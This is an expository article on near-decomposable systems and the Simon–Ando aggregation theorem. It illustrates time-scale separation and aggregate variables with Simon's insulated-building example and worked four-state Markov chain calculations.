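# Near-decomposability: when a system of many variables can be described by a few aggregates

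## Groups of variables that are strongly linked inside and weakly linked outside

A system of many interacting variables is nearly decomposable when the variables fall into groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. The main consequence, which Herbert Simon and Albert Ando worked out in 1961, is that after a short settling time, one number per group is enough to follow how the whole system develops. The idea began in economics and later found uses in queueing theory, biology and the philosophy of science.

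The standard illustration is an imaginary building in Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Its outer walls let no heat through, and its rooms are divided into cubicles. The thick walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, while the thin partitions between cubicles hardly insulate at all. Simon's diagram has eight cubicles in three rooms, and at the start each cubicle may have a different temperature. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a good deal from each other. Several days later, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

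Heat flows through a wall in proportion to the difference in temperature across it. At the start, predicting the flow from one room to the next requires the temperatures of the particular cubicles on either side of the wall. After some hours, the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, close to the average of their starting temperatures, so the difference across any wall is just the difference between two rooms. Heat still seeps through the thick walls and reaches the nearest cubicles first, but the partitions let it spread over the room faster than the wall lets more in. The cubicles therefore stay nearly equal while the room as a whole warms or cools. Three readings, one for each room, are now enough to predict how each room's temperature will change, instead of the original eight.

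Electrical systems can have this structure as well as thermal ones. In *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, Iwasaki and Bhandari describe two banks of capacitors with low-resistance lines inside each bank and a large resistor between them. Charge evens out within a bank almost at once but passes between the banks slowly, so an engineer can track the total charge in each bank and ignore the individual capacitors.

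### A rule of change and its rates of fading

Suppose someone notes the state of the building at regular intervals, as a row of numbers x(t) = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is the heat in cubicle i and all cubicles are the same size. Let pᵢⱼ be the fraction of the heat in cubicle i that passes to cubicle j during one interval, and pᵢᵢ the fraction that stays. The heat in cubicle j at the next reading is then the sum of xᵢpᵢⱼ over all i. With the fractions in a square table P, one row for each cubicle of origin, the rule for all cubicles at once is

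x(t+1) = x(t)P.

Every row of P adds up to 1, because the building loses no heat.

The same rule governs a Markov chain, a system that jumps at random among n states, with the chances of the next jump depending only on the present state. Here xᵢ(t) is the probability that the system is in state i at time t, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of a jump from i to j. Each variable belongs to one state, so a group of variables corresponds to a group of states. Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, describes Simon and Ando's result only for this case, because he was studying the queues that form in a computer running several programs.

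Some disturbances keep their shape as they die away. If a row of numbers v satisfies vP = λv, one step multiplies it by λ and t steps multiply it by λᵗ. The number λ is an eigenvalue of P, and the pattern v is a mode. When all the eigenvalues differ, every starting state is a sum of modes, and the absolute value of λ sets how fast each mode fades. The mode with λ = 1 is the equilibrium, which does not fade. A mode with λ = 0.1 loses 90% of its size at each step, while one with λ = 0.98 loses only 2%.

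The relaxation time of a mode is the time it takes to shrink to a little over a third of its initial size. For λ close to 1, this is about 1/(1−λ) steps, or 50 steps when λ = 0.98. In the building, differences between cubicles in the same room belong to modes with short relaxation times, while differences between rooms belong to modes with long ones.

### What "nearly decomposable" means

A block, which Simon calls a "subsystem", is a group of variables or states that interact strongly with each other. A matrix is completely decomposable when its states can be reordered, in the same way for rows and columns, so that square submatrices lie along the diagonal and every entry outside them is zero. Each of these submatrices is a block. Because the blocks don't affect one another, studying them one at a time is, as Courtois puts it, "trivially correct".

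A nearly decomposable matrix has small numbers in place of those zeros. Courtois writes it as a completely decomposable matrix plus a small correction, P = P* + εC. The entries of C are at most 1 in absolute value, and each of its rows adds up to zero so that the rows of P still add up to 1. The coupling, ε, is the largest total probability that any state has of leaving its own block in one step. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, also uses the term "maximum degree of coupling" and makes it one of the quantities on which the accuracy of the approximation depends. Simon's ε of 1962 is instead an upper limit on each entry outside the blocks. The two measures can differ in a large system. If a state has a hundred outside links of 0.001 each, every entry is small, but the state's total probability of leaving its block is 0.1 at every step.

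No fixed value of ε separates nearly decomposable systems from the rest. Simon wrote that the number of systems that qualify depends on how good an approximation one insists on, and that they are a vanishingly small fraction of all conceivable systems. He still held that they are common in nature, and supported this with examples, some of them quantitative, rather than a count. For instance, a typical covalent bond has an energy of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while a hydrogen bond has about 10. If the cutoff is set just below the energy of covalent bonds, the blocks of a chemical system are its molecules, and the weaker bonds are the links between them.

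Authors use "decomposable" in different senses. Courtois calls a matrix "decomposable", as opposed to "completely decomposable", when only the entries below the diagonal squares are zero. The entries above may be large, so earlier blocks can strongly affect later ones, but later blocks have no effect on earlier ones. He calls the matrix nearly decomposable when small numbers replace the zeros; a clearer name for this property is one-way near-decomposability. Simon meant weak links in both directions. In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (2002), he uses "nearly decomposable" as short for "nearly completely decomposable", and Iwasaki and Bhandari also treat the two phrases as equivalent. Simon's sense applies here unless "one-way" is specified.

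"Strong interaction" is also imprecise. Egidi and Marengo, in *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability*, identify three meanings: one part may depend more closely on another, the effect of one on the other may arrive sooner, or more of the possible links may exist. These often occur together in a business firm, but they are distinct. The coupling ε measures only how much probability leaves a block per step, regardless of how many links carry it.

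### A chain with four states

A four-state Markov chain gives a numerical example of all this. Its states form two blocks, A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}, and its transition matrix P is as follows.

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **from 1** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **from 2** | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0 |
| **from 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **from 4** | 0.016 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.684 |

Only two nonzero entries lie outside the blocks. At each step, 0.03 of the probability in state 2 moves to block B, and 0.016 of the probability in state 4 moves to block A. The coupling ε is the largest total probability of leaving a block from any one state, so ε = 0.03. Hartfiel's *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (1996) presents the general result with a matrix of the same two-block form, in which every entry inside a block is larger than the entries beside the block.

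Cutting the two links isolates the blocks, provided the probability each link carried stays in the state it came from. The rows of block A become (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), and those of block B become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7). In the isolated block A, state 1 passes 0.3 of its probability to state 2 at each step, and state 2 passes 0.6 of its own back. These flows balance when state 1 holds twice as much as state 2, so the block settles at an internal equilibrium with 2/3 of its probability in state 1 and 1/3 in state 2. In block B, state 3 passes 0.5 of its probability to state 4 and state 4 passes 0.3 back, so the internal equilibrium is 3/8 in state 3 and 5/8 in state 4.

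The probability removed by cutting the links between blocks can be reassigned in more than one way. If state 2's 0.03 were added to its transition to state 1 instead of to its probability of staying put, block A would settle at about 0.677 and 0.323. The choice makes little difference when the links are weak, and keeping the probability in place gives rounder numbers. In Courtois's notation, keeping it in place gives a matrix C whose second row is (0, −1, 1, 0), whose fourth row is roughly (0.53, 0, 0, −0.53), and whose other two rows are all zeros.

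In the isolated block A, an excess in state 1 matched by a shortfall in state 2, written (1, −1), becomes (0.1, −0.1) after one step, so the eigenvalue is 0.1. The same pattern in block B has the eigenvalue 0.2. After three steps, less than one per cent of any imbalance within either block remains. With the links between the blocks restored, the full matrix has the eigenvalues 1, 0.980, 0.195 and 0.079. The last two are close to the isolated blocks' 0.2 and 0.1. The eigenvalue 0.980 describes the slow exchange of probability between A and B, which has a relaxation time of about 50 steps. When blocks settle internally much faster than they settle with each other, the system has time-scale separation.

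Within a few steps, the way probability is divided among the states of a block hardly depends on where in the block the chain started. After three steps, the state probabilities are (0.662, 0.320, 0.014, 0.005) if the chain started in state 1 and (0.640, 0.310, 0.027, 0.023) if it started in state 2. In both cases, state 1 has about 67.4 per cent of the probability still in block A, close to the 66.7 per cent it has in the isolated block. The total for the block still differs, at 0.98 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, because only state 2 has a link to the outside. That total is an aggregate variable, a single number that describes a whole block as the mean temperature describes a room.

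### From partial equilibrium to the two propositions

In an economy, almost every price depends to some degree on almost every other. Economists studying a single market nevertheless treat the rest of the economy as given, which is called partial equilibrium analysis. This would be justified if the omitted links were zero, and earlier work had dealt with systems that split into independent parts in this way. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon 1961, cited by later authors as Simon and Ando) dealt with links that are weak but present. It represented such a system as a set of independent blocks overlaid with an aggregate system that has one variable per block. This separates the short run from the long run, and it gave economists a justification for leaving out weak links. The building example comes from the same article.

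Simon thought that real economies largely have the required form. He wrote that the price of a commodity depends significantly only on the prices and quantities of a few others and on some overall magnitudes such as the average price level, and that the strong links follow the main flows of raw materials and half-finished goods. He made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy, so the definition needs some adjustment to fit.

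Simon took the idea outside economics in April 1962, in the lecture to the American Philosophical Society that became *The Architecture of Complexity*. Levin recalls in *The Architect of Complexity* that interest in general systems theory, the search for principles common to physical, biological and social systems, was then beginning to accelerate. Simon was wary of this search because such different systems might have only trivial properties in common. But he thought they did share near-decomposability, among other properties, and he used an argument from evolution to explain why.

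He summed up the theory in two propositions without any mathematics. In the short run, each block behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, a block's behaviour depends on the others only "in an aggregate way". This long-run influence need not be small. In the building, it eventually determines the temperature of every room, but it depends on only one number per room, and the initial arrangement of warm and cool cubicles within each room no longer matters.

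Whether two blocks are independent therefore depends on the time scale, as Weinberger points out in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*. Two rooms in Simon's building are very nearly independent over an hour, but clearly not over a week. The rooms keep drifting until the whole building reaches a common temperature, so treating a room as settled is an approximation. It holds as long as heat flow within the room outweighs heat flow through its walls.

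## The Simon–Ando theorem and its four stages

Simon's two propositions of 1962 put into words a pair of theorems about what happens when the rule of change P acts many times. Ando and Simon proved them for matrices whose entries outside the blocks approach zero. The theorems therefore hold when the links between blocks are weak enough, but they don't specify how weak that is for any particular system. The version below is Courtois's restatement for Markov chains. The proof breaks the motion of the chain into modes, sorts the modes by speed and compares them with those of the isolated blocks.

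### Sorting the modes by speed

The theorem starts from the completely decomposable matrix P* in P = P* + εC. No probability leaves a block of P*, so each block has its own equilibrium and therefore the eigenvalue 1. With N blocks, P* has the eigenvalue 1 exactly N times, and its other eigenvalues are all smaller than 1 in absolute value, provided that every state in a block can be reached from every other state in that block and no block cycles through its states in a fixed order.

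Let δ* be the smallest distance between any two of these other eigenvalues, or between any of them and 1. In the four-state example, these eigenvalues are 0.1 and 0.2, so δ* is 0.1.

Restoring the links between blocks turns P* back into P. The eigenvalues of a matrix change continuously with its entries, so for any δ > 0, weak enough links keep every eigenvalue of P within δ of its counterpart in P*. If δ is much smaller than δ*, the eigenvalues of P fall into two separate groups. N of them, one per block, lie within δ of 1, and the rest are at least δ* − δ away from 1. One of the N is exactly 1 because the chain as a whole loses no probability. In the example, the eigenvalues near 1 are 1 and 0.980, and the rest are 0.195 and 0.079.

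To each mode v belongs a column u with Pu = λu, and if the two are scaled so that vu = 1, the entry uₖ is the amount of the mode present in a chain that starts in state k. The product uv is a square matrix, Z(λ). When all the eigenvalues differ, P is the sum of the matrices λZ(λ). Multiplying Z(λ) by itself gives Z(λ) again, and multiplying it by the matrix of any other mode gives zero, so raising P to the power t only raises each λ to the power t:

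Pᵗ = Z(1) + Σ(slow) λᵗZ(λ) + Σ(fast) λᵗZ(λ).

The slow sum runs over the N − 1 eigenvalues just below 1, and the fast sum runs over those further from 1. The (k, l) entry of Pᵗ is the probability that a chain started in state k is in state l after t steps, and zₖₗ(λ) is the initial value of one mode's contribution to that probability. Z(1) is the part that does not decay, and each of its rows is the equilibrium distribution of the whole chain.

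In the same expansion for the isolated blocks, the N largest eigenvalues are all exactly 1, so the terms that change slowly under P are constant under P*.

### The two theorems

Hold P* and C fixed and let only ε vary. The theorem on fast modes is then as follows. For every ξ > 0 there is an ε₁ > 0 such that, whenever ε < ε₁,

|zₖₗ(λ) − z*ₖₗ(λ*)| < ξ

for all states k and l and every fast eigenvalue λ, where λ* is the matching eigenvalue of P* and z*ₖₗ(λ*) the matching entry for the isolated blocks. In other words, the fast modes of the linked system are nearly those of the blocks taken separately.

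For the theorem on slow modes, let qⱼ be the share of state j in the internal equilibrium of its block. For every ω > 0 there is an ε₂ > 0 such that, whenever ε < ε₂,

|zᵢⱼ(λ) − qⱼ a(I, J, λ)| < ω

for every eigenvalue λ near 1, including 1 itself, and for any state i in block I and any state j in block J. The number a(I, J, λ) is the mode's total contribution to block J, averaged over the starting states in I with the weights qᵢ. It depends on the two blocks but not on the states within them. So a slow mode spreads its contribution to a block in the proportions of the internal equilibrium, and the contribution is nearly the same wherever in block I the chain began.

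Within each block, the entries of a slow mode v are nearly proportional to the block's internal equilibrium. One step of the chain multiplies these entries by λ, which barely changes them because λ is close to 1. During that step, the block's own links act on the entries nearly as they would in isolation, and the weak links add or remove an amount of order ε. The isolated block would therefore leave the entries almost unchanged, and the only pattern it leaves exactly unchanged, apart from overall size, is its internal equilibrium. A similar argument shows that the entries of the column u are nearly equal within each block.

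In the example, the slow mode is (0.340, 0.167, −0.189, −0.319) when the chain starts in state 1. It adds probability to block A and takes the same amount from block B. State 1 accounts for 67.0 per cent of the change in A, compared with 66.7 per cent in the isolated block, and state 3 for 37.2 per cent of the change in B, compared with 37.5 per cent. Starting in state 2 instead multiplies the whole mode by 0.93. The entries of Z(1) and Z(0.980) differ from the theorem's formula by at most about 0.013.

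The theorems fix the blocks first, then the required accuracy, and then guarantee that a small enough coupling will meet it. No single ε works for all blocks, because a block that settles slowly has a second pattern that it hardly changes in one step. If the 0.3 and 0.6 in block A were 0.003 and 0.006, its internal equilibrium would be the same, but the second eigenvalue of the isolated block would be 0.991 instead of 0.1, and a coupling of 0.03 would no longer count as weak. The theorems also don't give the size of the error at a given ε. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) contains a nearly completely decomposable chain for which a general bound on the aggregation error can't be tightened, so near-complete decomposability alone doesn't guarantee a better bound.

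### Three times and four stages

The three parts of Pᵗ matter at different times, and Courtois marks the changes with the times T₁, T₂ and T₃. After T₁, every entry of the fast sum is smaller than a chosen tolerance. Until T₂, the powers λᵗ of the slow eigenvalues are still close to 1, so the slow sum has barely decayed. After T₃, every entry of the slow sum is below the tolerance as well.

As ε shrinks, T₁ approaches the settling time of the isolated blocks, which doesn't depend on ε, while T₂ and T₃ grow without limit. Weak enough links can therefore make the gap between T₁ and T₂ arbitrarily large. This time-scale separation has to hold for every block, so the slowest block sets T₁ for the whole system. *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (Yu, Delvenne and colleagues, 2020) expresses this as a requirement that the escape time between groups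 exceed all the mixing times inside them.

The three times divide the history of the system into four stages.

| Stage | Period | What changes | Description by aggregates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-run dynamics | up to T₁ | proportions inside blocks | not yet valid |
| Short-run equilibrium | T₁ to T₂ | almost nothing | valid, but the totals stand still |
| Long-run dynamics | T₂ to T₃ | block totals | valid and informative |
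| Long-run equilibrium | after T₃ | nothing | valid, with constant totals |

During the short-run dynamics, each block moves as if it were alone. Its total probability hardly changes, but the total isn't enough to predict how much the block will pass to other blocks, because that depends on how much of the probability is in the states with outside links. Once the block reaches its internal equilibrium, those states hold a known share of the total, so future block totals can be predicted from the current ones. Until T₂ the totals barely change, so this is of little use. It becomes useful in the long-run dynamics, when the N block totals are changing and those N numbers are enough to predict the change.

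Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, describe the stages using two properties that are easy to confuse. A system is decomposable when its blocks can be studied separately, and aggregable when a few block variables are enough to predict their own future values. Before the blocks settle, the system is decomposable but not aggregable. During the short-run equilibrium it is both, and during the long-run dynamics it is aggregable but no longer decomposable. By then the weak links have moved a large share of the probability between blocks, so an analysis that ignores them gets the block totals wrong.

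For the four-state chain, take a tolerance of 0.01 for T₁ and T₃, and let T₂ be the time at which the slow mode has shrunk by a tenth. Then T₁ is 3 steps, T₂ is about 5 and T₃ is about 176. The short-run equilibrium lasts only about two steps because a coupling of 0.03 is not very weak. If both links were ten times weaker, T₁ would still be 3 steps, but T₂ would be about 53 and T₃ about 1,750.

### The example from state 1

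The next table follows the chain starting in state 1. The last two columns show how the probability inside each block is divided.

| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Total in A | Share of A in state 1 | Share of B in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 70.0% | – |
| 3 | 0.662 | 0.320 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.981 | 67.4% | 75.8% |
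| 10 | 0.619 | 0.299 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.919 | 67.4% | 46.5% |
| 34 | 0.513 | 0.247 | 0.097 | 0.144 | 0.759 | 67.5% | 40.4% |
| 100 | 0.386 | 0.185 | 0.167 | 0.262 | 0.571 | 67.7% | 39.0% |
| 300 | 0.342 | 0.163 | 0.192 | 0.304 | 0.504 | 67.7% | 38.7% |

The shares within block A settle in about three steps. From then on, the share of state 1 rises by only about a third of a percentage point, while the block's total falls from 0.98 to its final value of 0.503. The slow eigenvalue, 0.980, gives this decline a half-life of about 34 steps, and the total is close to halfway at step 34.

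The internal equilibrium also explains the speed of the decline. Once a third of block A's probability is in state 2, which sends 0.03 of its probability to block B at each step, block A loses about 0.01 of its total per step. Five-eighths of block B's probability is in state 4, which sends back 0.016 of its probability, so block B also loses 0.01 of its total per step. The difference between the two totals is therefore multiplied by 0.98 at each step. Calculating with only the two totals gives 0.752 for block A at step 34, and the full matrix gives 0.759.

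In Courtois's terminology, a block's cohesiveness is the probability that a chain that has been in the block for a long time will still be there after the next step. It is also the largest eigenvalue of the block's submatrix of P, before the probability of leaving the block is added back. Both blocks here have a cohesiveness of 0.990. Courtois shows that a matrix is nearly completely decomposable if and only if the cohesiveness of every block is close enough to 1.

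Block B's proportions are further from their internal equilibrium. At step 10, state 3 has 46.5 per cent of the block's probability, compared with 37.5 per cent at equilibrium, because nearly all of that probability arrived recently and all of it entered through state 3. This doesn't contradict the theorem on slow modes, which bounds an absolute difference, not a ratio. At step 10, the permanent part contributes 0.192 to state 3 and the slow part subtracts 0.154. The difference is small, so a small error in either part changes the proportions a lot. In absolute terms, state 3 is never more than about 0.0075 away from 37.5 per cent of the block's total. The error also has little effect on the block totals, because an almost empty block sends little probability back.

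### What the short run reveals about the long run

Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, describe the middle stages by the form of the state. Let c₁, …, cₖ be the equilibria of the separate blocks. During what they call short-term stabilization, the row of probabilities is close to (α₁c₁, …, αₖcₖ), where the weights αᵢ are constant and depend on the starting state. During middle-run evolution, it is close to (β₁c₁, …, βₖcₖ), which has the same form, but the weights βᵢ change over time.

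Their blocks are not quite isolated, however. A block's stochastic complement is the chain an observer would record by watching the system only while it is inside that block. Probability that leaves the block is reassigned to the state through which it eventually returns. In the example, the system always returns to block A through state 1 after leaving from state 2, so the complement adds state 2's 0.03 probability of leaving to its probability of moving to state 1. State 1's share of block A is then 67.7 per cent, the same as in the long-run equilibrium of the full chain. For block B, the complement gives state 3 a share of 38.7 per cent, which is also the final value in the table. The small drift in the shares is therefore the difference between the shares found by cutting the links out of a block and those found by following the links back to it.

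Meyer and Wessell use the theorem in reverse, to find unknown blocks. They rescale a table of similarities between data points until each row and column sums to 1. Each block's equilibrium is then uniform, so during the middle stages all members of a block have nearly the same probability. They then find the clusters by running the chain for a while and grouping the data points whose probabilities are nearly equal.

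They also write that Simon and Ando proved that the short run completely determines the long-term equilibrium. That is true of the proportions inside the blocks but not of the division between them. Suppose state 4 sent 0.032 of its probability to state 1 instead of 0.016, and kept 0.016 less. A chain starting in state 1 would have the same probabilities for the first three steps, since nothing has reached state 4 by step 2. But the long-run share of block A would be 67 per cent instead of 50. The weak links between blocks determine these shares, so observations that end before those links have had time to act contain almost no information about them.

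### Systems whose totals are not conserved

Simon and Ando's theorem covers linear systems in general, including those in which quantities grow or shrink. Shpak and colleagues set out this general version, in which the path of a single variable is the sum of five terms. One term is the leading mode of the whole system. Two come from the variable's own block, which contributes a leading mode, corresponding to the block's internal equilibrium, and faster modes. The other two are the leading modes and the faster modes of the other blocks. Contributions from outside the block carry a small factor ξ because they reach the variable only through weak links.

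For tolerances chosen in advance, there are then four times, numbered T₀ to T₃ in this version. After T₀, the block's own fast modes are negligible beside its leading mode. Before T₁, all terms with the factor ξ are negligible. After T₂, the fast modes of every block are negligible beside the leading ones. After T₃, the leading mode of the whole system outweighs everything else. This eventually happens however small ξ is. If one block grows by 2 per cent per step and another by 1 per cent, an influence of the faster block that starts at a thousandth of the slower block's size overtakes the slower block after about 700 steps.

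Shpak and colleagues apply this to populations evolving by mutation and selection. The variables are the frequencies of genotypes, and a candidate block is a high-fitness genotype together with its mutational neighbours. A population would first settle around the local fitness peaks and only much later move between them. They find that a wide range of fitness landscapes meet the condition, some trivially, if the genome changes by point mutations and the mutation rate is low enough. Genetic recombination makes the condition hard to meet.

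Yu and colleagues studied a nonlinear system, a standard test model of a power grid. It consists of three identical copies of a smaller grid, joined by a few extra lines and one extra node. The state of each node is the phase of an oscillating voltage. The researchers scored each group of nodes by averaging two numbers between 0 and 1, called retention and mixing. Retention is the probability that a random walker on the network hasn't left the group after t steps, and mixing measures how close a walker confined to the group has come to its settled distribution. After 64 steps, the three copies scored between 0.75 and 0.81, while the two halves of an arbitrary division scored 0.61 and 0.65. The researchers then replaced one group with a single aggregate phase and simulated the full nonlinear equations. The rest of the grid behaved nearly as before when the group was one of the copies, but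 very differently when it was one of the arbitrary halves.

Their own theorem concerns one group at a time. If a group has high retention and high mixing at some time t, then for times shorter than t, the group's response to a disturbance can be ignored when describing the rest of the system, and for times longer than t, one variable is enough to represent the group. The other groups don't need to have any structure. When the whole system divides into groups with comparable time scales, Simon and Ando's theorem follows as a special case.

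### Several levels

The aggregate variables follow a linear rule of their own, and if its matrix is also nearly decomposable, as it may be, they can be aggregated again. Courtois illustrates this with a matrix that has large entries in four diagonal squares, medium-sized entries linking the squares in pairs, and very small entries between the pairs. Four aggregate variables describe the system at one level, and two describe it at the next.

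The stages then follow one another up the hierarchy. When the blocks at one level stop behaving independently, the larger blocks above them start moving towards their own internal equilibrium. In a building, for example, the long-run dynamics of the cubicles are the short-run dynamics of the rooms.

Two copies of the four-state chain provide an example. At each step, the system jumps with probability 0.0001 to the same state in the other copy, and otherwise follows P. The eight eigenvalues of the combined chain fall into three groups. The eigenvalues 1 and 0.9998 correspond to the total probability in each copy, two close to 0.980 correspond to the exchange between blocks A and B within each copy, and the remaining four are 0.195 or less. States settle within their blocks in about 3 steps, and the blocks within a copy settle with each other in a couple of hundred. The difference between the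 copies has a half-life of about 3,470 steps.

The long-run equilibrium can be approximated by multiplying shares from the top down. Each copy has half of the probability, block A has about half of that, and state 1 has two-thirds of block A's share. This gives 0.167 for state 1 of either copy, compared with the exact figure of 0.170. Courtois recommends solving large systems this way, with one small equilibrium problem per block at each level instead of one large problem for all the states.

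Not every level has four clearly marked stages. In a network with three levels, Yu and colleagues joined nodes in the same group of 16 with probability 0.85, other nodes in the same group of 64 with probability 0.055, and the rest with a lower probability. As the walk went on, the best-scoring set containing a given node grew from the node alone to its group of 16, then to its group of 64, and then to the whole network of 256. *HSC* (2017), which uses the theorem to find clusters within clusters, notes that the smaller blocks mix more thoroughly than the larger ones that contain them, so their early stages are shorter and harder to tell apart.

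### Equal eigenvalues and Hartfiel's proof

The spectral proof assumes that the eigenvalues of P are all different, and that those of P* are too, apart from the repeated 1. P can then be written as a sum with one matrix Z(λ) per eigenvalue, whereas the powers of a matrix with repeated eigenvalues may also include terms such as tλᵗ. The assumption also makes δ* greater than zero, so each fast mode of P has one definite counterpart among the isolated blocks.

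Strictly speaking, the assumption rules out any system with two identical blocks, such as a building with two identical rooms. In the two copies of the four-state chain, every mode of the combined chain spreads equally over both copies, with the same or opposite signs, however rare the jumps between them. No single mode is close to a mode of one isolated copy, so the theorem on fast modes fails as stated. But the two modes in each pair fade at almost the same rate, and combining them gives exactly the modes of the separate copies. The system therefore still behaves as we would expect from the theorem.

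A milder form of this appears whenever two eigenvalues are close. In the single four-state chain, the fast eigenvalues of the isolated blocks are only 0.1 apart. The matrix Z(0.079) differs from its isolated counterpart by as much as 0.12 in one entry, but the sum of the two fast matrices differs from the isolated sum by at most 0.016. Distinct eigenvalues are therefore more a requirement of this way of writing the proof than a condition on the systems it applies to.

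Hartfiel stated the result in terms of the powers of the matrix, without separating them into modes. In a matrix with two diagonal blocks, those blocks first approach matrices F₁ and F₂, each with identical rows, in fairly few steps. The blocks in the first column then approach multiples of F₁, and those in the second column approach multiples of F₂, until the whole power approaches a matrix whose block rows are both (αF₁, βF₂), with α and β nonnegative. The tenth power of the four-state matrix is partway through this process.

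| | in 1 | in 2 | in 3 | in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **from 1** | 0.619 | 0.299 | 0.038 | 0.044 |
| **from 2** | 0.601 | 0.290 | 0.048 | 0.061 |
| **from 3** | 0.058 | 0.023 | 0.349 | 0.569 |
| **from 4** | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.343 | 0.559 |

The two rows of the upper left square are nearly the same, and each has 67.4 per cent of its sum in state 1. The rows of the lower right square agree equally well. The other two squares have not yet reached their final proportions. The upper right square has 46 and 44 per cent of its row sums in state 3, compared with 38 per cent in the square below it. Block B showed the same irregularity, which fits Hartfiel's account, in which the off-diagonal squares reach their final proportions only in the later phase.

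Hartfiel called his proof qualitative. It establishes the order in which the parts of the matrix converge and the form they converge to. Simon and Ando's proof needs the extra assumption about eigenvalues, but it links each stage to particular modes, whose eigenvalues determine how many steps the stage lasts.

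## Where weak links are not enough: slow blocks, one-way influence and uneven time scales

### A block that settles too slowly

The more slowly the blocks settle, the weaker the links between them have to be. The following version of the four-state chain has the same links between blocks as before, but the two states of block A exchange hardly any probability with each other.

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
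|---|---|---|---|---|
| **from 1** | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| **from 2** | 0.005 | 0.965 | 0.03 | 0 |
| **from 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **from 4** | 0.016 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.684 |

The coupling ε is still 0.03, but the isolated block A now has the eigenvalue 0.99 instead of 0.1, so an imbalance between its states has a relaxation time of about 100 steps. At a loss of 3 per cent per step, state 2 would send 95 per cent of its contents to block B in that time. With the tolerances used for the original chain, the isolated block needs about 390 steps to settle, while the slowest mode of the full chain loses a tenth of its size in about six. T₁ should come well before T₂ but comes long after it, so there is no short-run equilibrium.

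As a result, the total probability in block A is a poor predictor of what happens next. After 34 steps, a chain that starts in state 1 has 95 per cent of its probability in block A, and one that starts in state 2 has 49 per cent. In the original chain, the figures were 76 and 74 per cent. The long-run estimate is also wrong. In isolation, block A settles with half of its probability in each state, and a calculation based on those proportions gives the block 40 per cent of the total probability. The correct figure is 72 per cent, because state 1 ends up with seven-eighths of the block's probability.

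The eigenvalues of the full matrix are 1, 0.984, 0.966 and 0.194. Two blocks should produce two eigenvalues near 1, but this chain has three. One remedy is to use three aggregate variables, with states 1 and 2 as separate blocks. The coupling rises slightly, to 0.035, but block B is now the only block with more than one state, and it still settles within a few steps. The three-variable description has slow eigenvalues of 0.984 and 0.966, which match those of the full chain to three decimal places. The other remedy is to weaken the links until the flow between the blocks is small compared with 0.01, the fraction of an imbalance that block A removes in one step.

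The condition thus depends on a ratio of speeds, ε divided by 1 − λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue below 1 of any isolated block. This ratio is about 0.04 for the original chain and 3 for the modified one. Yu and colleagues reach the same conclusion with two blocks of two states each. To keep the error at about 0.1, the links between the blocks have to be of the same order as the slower block's internal exchange, or weaker. Courtois's 1975 error analysis also made accuracy depend on the "indecomposability" of the blocks as well as on ε. A block that could almost be split again, like the modified block A, is a bad candidate for a single aggregate variable.

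### Many weak links, or a few strong ones

Many individually weak links can add up to a strong influence. Suppose a system's states are grouped into blocks of ten. At each step, the system has a probability of 0.0001 of moving to each state outside its current block. Otherwise, it is equally likely to end up in any of the ten states inside the block, including the one it is already in.

| Blocks | Outside links per state | Total leaving per step | Each link inside |
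|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.009 | 0.0991 |
| 100 | 990 | 0.099 | 0.0901 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 0.999 | 0.0001 |

With a hundred blocks, an inside link is still 900 times as strong as an outside one, but a state loses a tenth of its probability to other blocks at each step. With a thousand blocks, inside and outside links are equally strong, so the system no longer divides into blocks, even though no outside link has become stronger.

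Power engineers face the opposite situation, in which a few strong lines connect areas that have many lines inside them. Chow and Kokotovic (1985), in *Time scale modeling of sparse dynamic networks*, use separate parameters for time scale and weak coupling, and derive bounds on them that determine when a sparse network has two time scales. Romeres, Dörfler and Bullo, in *Novel Results on Slow Coherency in Consensus and Power Networks*, define a node ratio d and an area ratio δ. The node ratio is the largest total weight of any node's links to other areas, divided by the smallest total weight of any node's links within its own area. The area ratio is the largest total weight of links leaving any area, divided by the product of that same smallest within-area total and the number of nodes in the smallest area.

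The ratios d and δ can differ a lot. If each area has 24 nodes, each node has inside links of total weight 3, and a single line of weight 1 leaves each area, then d is 1/3, which is not small, but δ is 1/72. The line strongly affects the node it attaches to, but the area's average moves slowly because only one node in 24 has an outside link. Romeres and colleagues prove that the area averages follow a reduced model with an error of order δd, provided both ratios are below certain thresholds.

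Those thresholds depend on the network, so slow blocks can still be a problem. An area made of two dense halves with one line between them can have small values of both ratios and still settle slowly. The reduced model can also contain negative links between areas, even if every link in the original network is positive, because it includes a correction for the small differences that persist inside each area.

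### Influence in one direction

The world economy strongly affects a small country, which has little effect on the world economy. Simon and Ando's theorem doesn't cover this case, but in 1963 Ando and the economist Franklin Fisher extended it to one-way nearly decomposable systems, in which only the backward links (here, from the small country to the world economy) have to be weak. A feedforward neural network is the limiting case, with no backward links.

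According to Courtois, the conclusions carry over with the necessary changes. In the short run, an analyst can ignore the weak feedback but must keep the strong forward links. In the long run, the feedback matters, and aggregate variables representing each block's short-run equilibrium are enough to follow the system's behavior.

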